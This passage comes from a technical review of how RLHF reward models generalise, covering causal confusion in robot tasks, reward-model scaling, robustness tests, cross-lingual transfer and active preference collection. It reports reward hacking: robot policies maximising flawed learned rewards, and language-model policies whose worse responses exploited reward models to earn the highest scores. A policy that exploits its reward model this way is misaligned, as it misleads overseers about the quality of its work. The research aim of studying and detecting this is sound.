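| Scratching | 86.9% accurate, 0% success | 91.8% accurate, 0.3% success | 92.8% accurate, 1% success | 97% |

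Poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain these failures. In the reaching task with the most data, the failing policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and a successful policy scored 3.4. Under the true reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6.

Tien and colleagues call the problem causal confusion, meaning that a reward model bases its scores on something that accompanies success in the training data but does not cause it. In the recorded reaching movements, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the learned reward function partly rewarded speed. The new policy folded its arm and spun much faster than in any recorded movement. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions instead of the distance between them. As a result, a spoon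 behind the person's head scored better than one at the mouth.

Suppose 98% of recorded movements end in front of the face and 2% end behind the head, at similar distances from the mouth. Used as a reward, the signed difference correctly ranks every pair in which both movements end in front, and these are 96% of all pairs. In nearly all the remaining pairs, one movement ends in front and one behind, and the signed difference is right about half the time. Its accuracy is therefore about 98%, yet the policy that maximises this reward moves the spoon as far behind the head as the arm can reach. A reward model that has learned the true distance but confuses movements of nearly equal quality might be only 97% accurate and still produce a robot that feeds the person.

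Extra parameters can make the first reward model even more accurate by helping it distinguish more finely between movements in front of the face. Its error on movements behind the head stays the same, or grows if the finer fit extrapolates badly. Held-out comparisons can't reveal this error because they rarely include the movements on which the two reward models disagree.

Tien and colleagues enlarged the network from two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, to three layers of 256, and measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one with a standard metric for reward functions. The larger network was closer to the true reward on states from the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on states the new policy reached (0.707 against 0.598). Behaviour improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In the reaching task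 with the same amount of data, it improved at first and then became worse than with the smallest network. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to do worse, and in those cases the decline could be predicted from held-out accuracy.

In the study's most striking comparison, reward models trained on more data had higher validation accuracy (99.5% against 98.5%) but led to worse behaviour. The simulated labellers in this comparison sometimes chose the worse movement, but a higher rate of mislabelling is an unlikely explanation, since the share of wrong labels was 2.7% in the medium dataset and 2.9% in the large one. Noise had the same mixed effect as extra capacity. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the truth on the training states than one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states the new policy reached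 (0.164 against 0.130).

The larger datasets also added less coverage than their size suggests. Tien and colleagues compared every movement in a set with every other, so 780 comparisons came from 40 movements and 52,326 came from 324. The number of comparisons grew 67-fold, but the number of movements grew only eightfold, and all of them were generated in the same way. Extra comparisons of this kind make the ranking of the recorded movements more precise but rarely provide evidence against a false cue that all the movements share.

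Some of the failures had other causes. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. Representation error appeared in a version of the feeding task where the reward model received no information about the food. Success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. For scratching, more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs were not enough, but adding an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched improved behaviour sharply.

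These results seem to contradict those of Gao and colleagues, where larger reward models were more robust. The most likely reason is pretraining. Tien and colleagues' networks started from random values, so adding units only made them more flexible. A larger GPT-3 model also has features learned through more processing of text, and these can favour the right cue over the false one before any preference data is collected.

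### Which tests improve with scale

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, found a way to get many more human judgements without hiring labellers. They took pairs of answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the winner. This gave about 15 million comparisons, on which they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each comparison once. They tracked the loss on twelve test sets as training went on. The results differed by type of test:

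- **Adversarial tests** pair a good response with one that contains a planted error, or that reads well but is incomplete or off-topic. Loss fell steadily with more comparisons at all three sizes.
- **Objective tests** pair a correct response with an incorrect one, for example in mathematics or programming. With more comparisons, the largest model improved on all six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The smallest did not generalise to any of them.
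- **Subjective tests** use the preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. More comparisons brought no lasting improvement at any size, and the two larger models scored about the same.

More data and more parameters both helped on the objective tests, but neither could make up for a lack of the other. Votes can train a model to favour correct answers, but only if it can recognise them, and a small model may lack the knowledge to do so.

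Wang and colleagues explain the subjective results partly by style. Long answers tend to win votes, and early in training their reward model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. Training on more comparisons raised accuracy when the shorter answer had won without lowering it when the longer one had. The reward model therefore came to rely less on length, but it was being tested against the preferences of chatbot users and GPT-4, which depend on style. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. But more comparisons still didn't help, and the correction made little difference to the results for trained annotators' preferences, so style can't be the whole explanation.

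The choice of judge also affected the results after optimisation. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter language model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, results improved until the reward model had seen about 10 million comparisons. The 72-billion-parameter reward model also did clearly better there than the smaller one. On AlpacaEval, whose AI judge simply picks the better output, the largest reward model did best after 600,000 comparisons, and its results declined with more data.

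Judgements about one subject carried over to others surprisingly well. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 800,000 comparisons from StackExchange scored 76.7% on RMB, a broad benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The same number of comparisons gave 66.1% when they came from Quora and 59.5% when they came from Reddit. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics board gave 75.0%. Coverage therefore does not require comparisons on every topic if a pretrained model's features connect the topics.

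The votes could also replace some purpose-made comparisons. On a test of polished but wrong responses, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 7,000 expert comparisons scored 78.9%. Training on the votes first raised this to 86.6%, higher than the 83.4% from 800,000 other comparisons without the votes. But for best-of-64 on Arena-Hard, the 800,000 comparisons were better, with 72.4% against 70.3%. In either case, a large supply of other human judgements, made for a different purpose, replaced the missing ones.

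### Small reward models with better comparisons

Most public preference datasets are much less carefully labelled than a company's own. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from such datasets and selected or relabelled 26 million of them. In the first stage, people checked labels using search engines, language models and written guidelines. The team then trained a reward model on the current data and looked for new pairs similar to those the model got wrong. Language models labelled these new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. In the second stage, reward models and language models processed the remaining millions of pairs automatically.

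The team trained reward models of several sizes on the result and averaged their scores over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in their comparison had 70 billion parameters and had trained on different data:

| Reward model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 (earlier model) | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
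| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on better comparisons outscored a model about forty times its size on average, although the larger model scored higher on two of the seven benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated comparisons also beat that much larger model on an average of six benchmarks. Size still helped when the data were the same, but so did the choice of pretrained model. At 8 billion parameters, Llama scored 6.5 points higher than Qwen, a bigger difference than the one between Qwen at 1.7 billion parameters and Qwen at 8 billion.

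Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve the initial reward model. Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on each of 39 public datasets and on all of them combined. The combined data gave an average score of 68.9, and the best single dataset gave 69.4. The half-point difference may be luck, since the best of 39 scores will tend to be high partly by chance. But if a lack of varied responses had been the main problem, combining the datasets should have brought a clear gain.

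The labels seem to have been a larger problem than the responses. Many pairs were ambiguous, and in early experiments that mixed comparisons with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn superficial cues such as formatting. The team also reversed the winner and loser in some discarded comparisons and added them to the training data, which raised the best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. The discarded pairs contained useful responses, but the wrong one was marked as better. For coverage, a dataset needs both the right kinds of response and reliable judgements of them.

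Human labels improved a reward model more when annotators had guidelines and tools. The model's initial score was 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4, and labels from annotators who also had guidelines and tools raised it to 74.2. In another test, relabelling by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

Even so, the small reward models benefited from knowledge stored in the parameters of much larger language models. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the comparisons, and these larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, helped to label the rest.

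The improvement carried over to a trained policy. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against different reward models. Its average score on four chat benchmarks was 33.2 before this training. It rose to 34.4 with an earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model, 38.2 with the new 4-billion-parameter one and 40.9 with the new 8-billion-parameter one.

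*HARVE* (2026) likewise found that size did not make up for other differences between reward models. It tested eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one of which had been altered to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. On most types of alteration, the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

### From a better reward model to a better policy

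*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data, by using each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 50.7 on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. With four sampled responses per prompt, the average rose to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger. With sixteen responses, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6, so the larger reward model's advantage shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6.

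On AlignBench, which tests general chat, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked, which leaves less noise to fit. This matches the difference Wang and colleagues found between objective and subjective tests.

Best-of-N improved the answers considerably more than reinforcement learning did with the same reward models. A small gain in the final policy is therefore hard to interpret, because the reward model may have improved very little, or reinforcement learning may have captured only part of a larger improvement.

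Hou and colleagues also used 11,000 mathematics questions to compare two ways of enlarging a reward model's training data. One added more solutions to the same questions, and the other added new questions with 40 solutions each. For the same total number of solutions, having more questions gave better best-of-4 and best-of-64 results. The labels recorded whether each solution was correct, so the experiment did not test learning from human comparisons, but it suggests that variety of prompts matters as well as variety of responses.

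*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found larger gains from size. Its reward models were language models that wrote out their verdicts, some after reasoning and some immediately. The policy was fixed at 4 billion parameters, while the reward model ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion. Across 16 combinations of policy and reward model, the policy gained about 136 Elo points with each doubling in the size of a reward model that answered immediately. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 136-point lead means winning about 69% of the time. For reward models that reasoned first, the gain was 116 points per doubling, but the 8-billion-parameter one produced a better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one (a peak rating of 1507 against 1451). These figures measure only the effect of size, so they don't show how many extra comparisons would match a given increase in parameters.

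Gao and colleagues varied both model size and the amount of preference data, but as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes, they found no explicit law for dataset size. Stiennon and colleagues' rates therefore remain the clearest way to compare the effect of adding parameters with that of adding human judgements, though they apply only to held-out accuracy.

Some studies of "data scaling" in RLHF vary the number of training prompts rather than the amount of preference data. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million prompts to the 1 million they used to train their policies. The reward model scores the policy's responses to these prompts, so the prompts add no human judgements. The added prompts did not improve performance, which peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then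 declined.

About 90% of the new prompts received a score above 0.5, which was supposed to mean that the policy's response was better than a strong reference answer. Shen and colleagues read the responses and found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited the reward model, with the most severe cases scoring highest. They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, and started training with programming and mathematics, where tests or known answers make scores more reliable. These changes raised the result on their test set by 1.1 points. Hou and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem with over 200,000 prompts. The reward model's scores kept rising throughout training, while results on most reasoning benchmarks soon levelled off.

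## Tests of reward models on unfamiliar responses

When a reward model scores a response unlike any that people compared, the score depends on the model's inductive bias. Researchers can test that bias without training a policy. They take comparisons with known winners, change the prompts or the responses, and count how often the reward model still scores the winner higher.

### Changing the prompt and changing the response

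LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed prompts and responses separately. They took an English reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant and tested it on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries of Reddit posts, which resemble its training data. They then machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

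They also measured calibration, which is how closely a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the response it scores higher being the preferred one. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of a hundred predictions, about eighty are right. The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
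|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Posts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the posts reduced it by only 2. If the calibration error comes entirely from overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 87% on the English text to about 86% on the translated summaries. Translation errors may have caused some of the accuracy loss by blurring the differences between summaries.

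An unfamiliar prompt probably does less harm than an unfamiliar response because it affects both scores, and any shift common to both cancels in the comparison. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This suggests that the scores depended more on the summary than on whether it matched the post. Policy training mainly changes the responses, so it causes the more harmful kind of shift.

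How a model stores its reward also affects its accuracy on unfamiliar data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compared separate reward models with DPO's implicit reward, starting both from the same pretrained models of 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new comparisons from the training dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On datasets from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward was about 3% less accurate on average and 7% at most. The implicit reward also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed.

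The difference also affected policy training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses from a 2-billion-parameter policy over two rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 5.9% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. Both rewards came from models of the same size, so parameter count can't explain the gap. The result supports Song and colleagues' suggestion that a separate reward model generalises better.

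In synthetic problems, *Policy Optimization in RLHF* finds a further benefit from also training the policy on new prompts without judgements. This helps only if the reward model scores the responses to those prompts correctly. When Shen and colleagues added 5 million prompts, many of the scores were wrong.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 current reward models on chat comparisons. It made five kinds of changes to the prompt, such as adding typing errors or a random web link at the end, and five to the responses, including using synonyms, translating the text and adding formatting. Ideally, none of these changes would affect which response is better. The study measured each model's confidence in the correct response, which can fall well before the model makes a mistake.

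All but four of the 26 reward models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence in at least one test. Translating the responses reduced confidence in 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it in 20. Among the prompt changes, the random web link affected the most models, reducing confidence in 13. Larger models were not clearly more robust. The InternLM2 reward models with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters had significant falls in four, seven and six of the ten tests, respectively, although the smallest may have been less confident to begin with.

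Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models to train two policies each, one on clean data and one on data with these changes. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses. The more confidence a reward model had lost in the earlier tests, the worse the policy trained on changed data did against the one trained on clean data (a rank correlation of −0.88).

### Preference information from pretraining

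The best reason to expect a larger model to replace some human judgements is that its pretraining text already contains a lot of evidence about what people value, including reviews, complaints, advice, and arguments about what makes an answer good. If the model has learned features that correlate with accuracy, relevance and tact, it only needs comparisons to learn which of these qualities people want and how much.

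Suppose pretraining narrows the plausible reward functions to a thousand. Identifying the right one takes about 10 bits of information. A judgement that favours the worse response 18% of the time provides at most 0.32 bits, so about 30 judgements could be enough in principle. Fitting 4,096 unrestricted weights would take thousands of judgements. The chosen reward function would also apply to kinds of response that nobody had judged.

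Transfer between languages is good evidence for this argument. English comparisons alone can't teach a model to judge answers in Korean, so the model must have learned the connection between the languages in pretraining. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on 86,000 English comparisons, or on machine translations of them into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. In all four languages, the English-trained models beat those trained on the language itself, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average.

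In Chinese chat, however, the English-trained models were right on 55% and 59% of pairs, 14 and 11 points below the Chinese-trained ones. The overall comparison may also favour English, because machine translation could have damaged the other training sets. Since the tests are translations too, they can't show whether Chinese or Korean readers' preferences differ from those of English readers.

Transfer was weaker on real human preferences. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) translated Reddit answers into Korean, Thai and Chinese and tested whether reward models trained on the English originals could predict which answer readers had preferred. The reward models were right 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 51% to 60% for the language model without this training. On science questions in Korean, training on English comparisons made no difference.

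Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on comparisons in one language and used them to train policies in others, for summarisation and open-ended dialogue. In the best cases, people preferred the policy's responses after this training to its earlier ones more than 70% of the time. Sometimes a reward model trained on another language produced a better policy than one trained on the policy's own language.

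A reward model's judgements can also carry over between subjects. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, using 69 combinations of tasks. LLaMA-30B, trained only to compare answers to Python programming problems, was right on 84% of pairs of answers about US history. When trained instead on easy pattern puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones. Larger models transferred better on tests like these, within the range of 3 to 30 billion parameters.

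The puzzle result matters for tasks that are too difficult for people to judge. If a reward model's preference for correct answers extends from easy problems to hard ones, developers could collect reliable judgements of easy work and use the model to judge the rest. But Clymer and colleagues could check the result because they knew the answers to the hard puzzles, and developers could not do this on tasks beyond human ability.

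### Preferences written into the prompt

A generative reward model is a language model that reads an instruction, a prompt and two responses, then outputs the letter of the better response. The instruction states the criteria, so a developer can ask for brevity or legal precision by changing it. If the model applied such criteria reliably, a written sentence could replace many comparisons.

Generative reward models may generalise better than ordinary ones. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same comparisons. The ordinary models were more accurate on new comparisons from that dataset, while the generative models were more accurate on RewardBench, whose comparisons came from elsewhere.

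*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well reward models apply a preference that the prompt states or implies. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts that each made a different response the right choice. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model can't succeed by applying one fixed standard of quality, because the best response changes with the prompt.

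| Reward model | Right on pairs | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for three paraphrases of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters), ordinary score | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion), ranks all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion), ranks all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), generative verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
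| Qwen3 (235 billion), scores each response separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion), scores each response separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best models chose correctly from four responses about half the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The 235-billion-parameter model scored only 3 points higher on pairs than a 7-billion-parameter model. Changing how the question was asked made a bigger difference, as the larger model scored 12 points lower when it rated each response separately. Part of that drop may come from ties, which Zhou and Li counted as errors.

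Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people checked only a fifth of the data, so the scores may not reflect how well reward models serve real users. Most of the preferences also concern style. Principles such as "be respectful" leave more to interpretation than style preferences do, and how a reward model applies them again comes from its training.

### When pretraining gives the wrong answer

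Clymer and colleagues also built tests in which the right response is unlike typical internet text. In a simplified example, the task is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though capitals would earn $100. After training on ordinary instructions, the 30-billion-parameter reward model often gave higher scores to the response that disobeyed to earn the money. It also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instructions called for inaccurate ones, and to answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

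A simple rule that needs no comparisons described the trained reward model's behaviour fairly well. The rule chooses the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one the language model predicts better. On pairs from new tasks, the reward model agreed with this rule 70% of the time but with the correct answer only 66% of the time. Larger models did no better on average than smaller ones on the tests designed to expose such errors. Across all the tests, larger models' mistakes coincided with the rule's more often than smaller models' mistakes did.

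Insufficient expressive power was not the main cause of these errors. When Clymer and colleagues trained the same model on at most 650 examples from each new kind of task, it became almost perfectly accurate on most of the tasks and averaged 94% on the 15 most challenging. The researchers had first removed misleading cues from the examples for some of these 15, so the figure may overstate how easily a few judgements would fix every error. Still, the model could represent the right distinction in most cases, but comparisons from the original task had not shown which distinction people wanted.

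Pretraining can also determine which values a reward model favors when the comparisons don't. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. In an earlier pair of models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons, the Llama-based model scored forms of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model scored forms of "Love" highest.

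Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, using identical comparisons and settings for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With roughly 100,000, the two became close, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both. Another pair, from other researchers, differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though those researchers used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

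Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. The labellers' judgements were the same for both reward models, so those judgements can't explain why the models differ. Christian and colleagues compared the underlying language models directly and found that the difference between these two words generally grew with model size, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In this case, larger models tended to have stronger leanings on a question the comparisons had not settled.

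One-word answers let the researchers check every possible response, but they are a narrow test because a model's preferences among single words may have little influence on which of two long answers it prefers.

### Separating parameters from training text

Larger language models are often trained on more or better text, so an apparent benefit of size may come from the text instead. A test could separate the two effects by using models that vary independently in parameter count and pretraining data, and training each as a reward model on the same comparisons.

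In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models of up to about 10 billion parameters, all on the same preference data. Replacing Llama, the most common starting point, with the best model of similar size raised RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%. They could predict a reward model's score from its parameter count and the underlying language model's scores on four benchmarks, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Adding estimates of what text the language model had trained on reduced the error to 1.7 points.

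These 40 models also differ in architecture and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Versions of a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model give clearer evidence:

| Training before the comparisons | RewardBench result |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 72.9 |
| Pretraining and example answers | 84.2 |
| The same, then DPO | 81.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 80.2 |

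Training on example answers added 11 points with no extra parameters and the same comparisons. Most of the gain was in difficult chat and safety. Example answers are also evidence of what people want, so the model was still learning about human preferences, but from another kind of data. Later training stages reduced the gain, which suggests that further training can also damage useful features.

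*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) varies model size and training text separately, but it tests mathematics. It compares a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens with a model four times as large trained on the same text, and with another of the original size trained with 10 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical text. The larger model was better at mathematics before reinforcement learning, but didn't benefit much more from reinforcement learning than the original model did. The extra text substantially increased the benefit. Mathematical answers can be checked, so these results may not hold for learning people's preferences.

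Responses without labels can also help. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues first trained a language model to write both responses in each pair, without telling it which was better, and then trained it on the labels. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the resulting reward model was 5.1 points more accurate on RewardBench than a generative reward model trained only on the labels, though part of the gain came from label smoothing, which the method also used. Training on unlabelled responses can improve the features that help a model judge new responses, but it provides no information about which response people prefer.

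### Labels from AI judges

A language model can also write the labels. This is much cheaper than paying people, and the model can label every response a policy produces, so the reward model gets training data on kinds of response that people never saw. But when the language model compares responses unlike those in its own training data, its labels are extrapolations too, and the reward model learns any mistakes in them as if they were human preferences.

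More AI labels reduce random errors but not systematic ones. In the earlier three-response example, people prefer the terse response to the padded one 82% of the time, so the padded response's true reward is 1.5 lower. Suppose an AI judge prefers the padded response 70% of the time. With 10,000 of its labels, the padded response's estimated reward would be about 0.85 higher than the terse one's, with a standard error of 0.02. With 100 human judgements, it would be around 1.5 lower, with a standard error of about 0.26. The human estimate is less precise but ranks the responses correctly.

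AI labels help most when the AI judge has information that the reward model lacks, such as search results, program tests or a larger model's factual knowledge. Human examples can also correct the judge's standards. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, relabelling without such examples hardly helped.

The same problem affects tests of reward models. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the new responses in their controlled test, and Zang and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare policies. If a reward model and the judge both overrate confident or polished answers, they will agree where people would see an error.

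### Detecting unreliable scores

A wrong score does less harm if developers can tell that it is unreliable. The reward model's confidence is a poor guide to reliability because it mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The model may predict 50% because people disagree about which response is better, or because it has learned nothing relevant to the two responses. More judgements would reduce only the second kind, called epistemic uncertainty. Extrapolation can also make a model very confident without evidence, as when the linear model gave the padded response a 95% chance of winning.

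LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model's confidence by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words in responses. Light damage reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration became better than on undamaged text. By then the responses were close to nonsense, so a prediction near 50% was reasonable. The translated summaries gave results similar to those from light damage that changed about 15% of words. A policy's unfamiliar responses are usually fluent, so they may also make the reward model overconfident.

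LeVine and colleagues also tried a separate measure of unfamiliarity, the energy score:

energy = −log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A higher value is supposed to mean that a pair is less familiar. When an English pair was compared with a pair containing translated summaries, the translated pair had the higher value about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified about 71% of the other.

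The energy score depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 10 to both rewards in a pair lowers the energy by 10, which makes the pair look more familiar. The energy score also fails on the responses that matter most during policy training, the unfamiliar ones that a reward model overrates, because their high rewards make them look familiar.

Label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues used in *GRAM*, limits the model's confidence during training. With a smoothing value of 0.1, the loss for a pair is lowest when the model gives the winner a probability of 90%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Smoothing therefore discourages extreme predictions on the training pairs, but it gives no separate signal that a new pair is unfamiliar.

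Stability under paraphrase isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. In Zhou and Li's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same ranking for all three paraphrases 42% of the time when it scored responses separately, but only 10% of the time when it ranked them together. Yet it judged 68% of pairs correctly when ranking them together and 53% when scoring separately. A ranking can stay the same across paraphrases because the responses get equal scores, which don't show which response is better.

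Another approach is to train several reward models and treat a response's reward as uncertain when their scores disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it, because the models share some errors.

In the earlier example, a single reward model overrated a rare type of response by 5 units, and with β at 0.5 the best policy produced it 69% of the time. Suppose five reward models agree on familiar responses but overrate this type by 5 units on average, with errors that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their scores leaves the shared error of 5. Using the lowest of the five scores reduces the error to about 3.8 on average. With an error of 3.8, the best policy would still produce this type of response about 18% of the time, compared with 1 in 10,000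 under the reference policy.

The findings of Christian and colleagues suggest building ensembles from different pretrained models. Five reward models built on Gemma may all prefer "love", and their agreement would hide the influence of pretraining. Adding models built on Llama would reveal it. But models with different names don't always provide independent evidence. Ahrabian and colleagues estimated that successive generations of Qwen were trained on very similar text, and models from different companies may have learned the same misconceptions from the internet. Disagreement can still help developers decide which responses people should judge next, but it won't identify a response that every model in the ensemble overrates.

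## Experiments on choosing which comparisons to collect

A policy can easily generate many responses to each prompt, but people can compare only a few of them. Active methods use an acquisition rule to choose the next pair for people to compare, aiming to improve coverage more than random selection would. The rule has to estimate where judgements are missing, and how much this estimate helps varies across experiments.

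### Rules for picking a pair

One common rule favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) samples pairs in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the first response wins. This weight is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so the rule picks a pair at 50% about five times as often as a pair at 95%. However, it also picks pairs for which p is near 50% because people disagree.

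Disagreement rules try to isolate epistemic uncertainty:

1. Train several reward models, or one model with several output layers, from different random starting points or on different samples of the comparisons.
2. For each candidate pair, have every model predict the chance that the first response wins.
3. Ask people about the pair on which the predictions vary most.

If four models all predict 50% for one pair, the variance of their predictions is zero. If two predict 10% and two predict 90% for another, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. The coin-toss rule treats these two pairs alike, while the disagreement rule selects only the second.

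D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments, chooses the pairs that most shrink the region of plausible reward functions. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a linear reward with weights w. If x is the difference between two responses' features, the judged pairs add up to a matrix

V = λI + Σ xxᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant that keeps V invertible before there are any data. With high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate ŵ, given by (w − ŵ)ᵀV(w − ŵ) ≤ b² for some constant b. Its volume is proportional to 1/√det V, so the rule selects pairs that maximise log det V. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x.

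Suppose the two features are accuracy and detail, and λ is 1. People have judged 99 pairs that differ by one unit in accuracy alone and 3 pairs that differ by one unit in detail alone. V has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 400. The plausible weights form an ellipse that extends b/10 on either side of the estimated weight for accuracy and b/2 on either side of the estimated weight for detail.

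| Candidate pair's difference in accuracy and detail | New determinant | Reduction in the ellipse's area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 404 | 0.5% |
| 0 and 1 | 500 | 10.6% |
| 1 and 1 | 504 | 10.9% |

Another comparison about accuracy would help very little here, while one about detail would help a lot. When used to select one pair at a time, this rule is the one Zhu and colleagues suggested for collecting data. V doesn't depend on which option wins, so developers can choose a whole batch before anyone judges it. Finding the best batch is hard, but adding the best pair one at a time achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in log det V.

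Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, using a known reward to generate the judgements. Their algorithm stopped selecting pairs from each batch once the determinant reached the value it would have had if every pair had been judged once. This version performed best and needed far fewer comparisons than the versions without optimal design.

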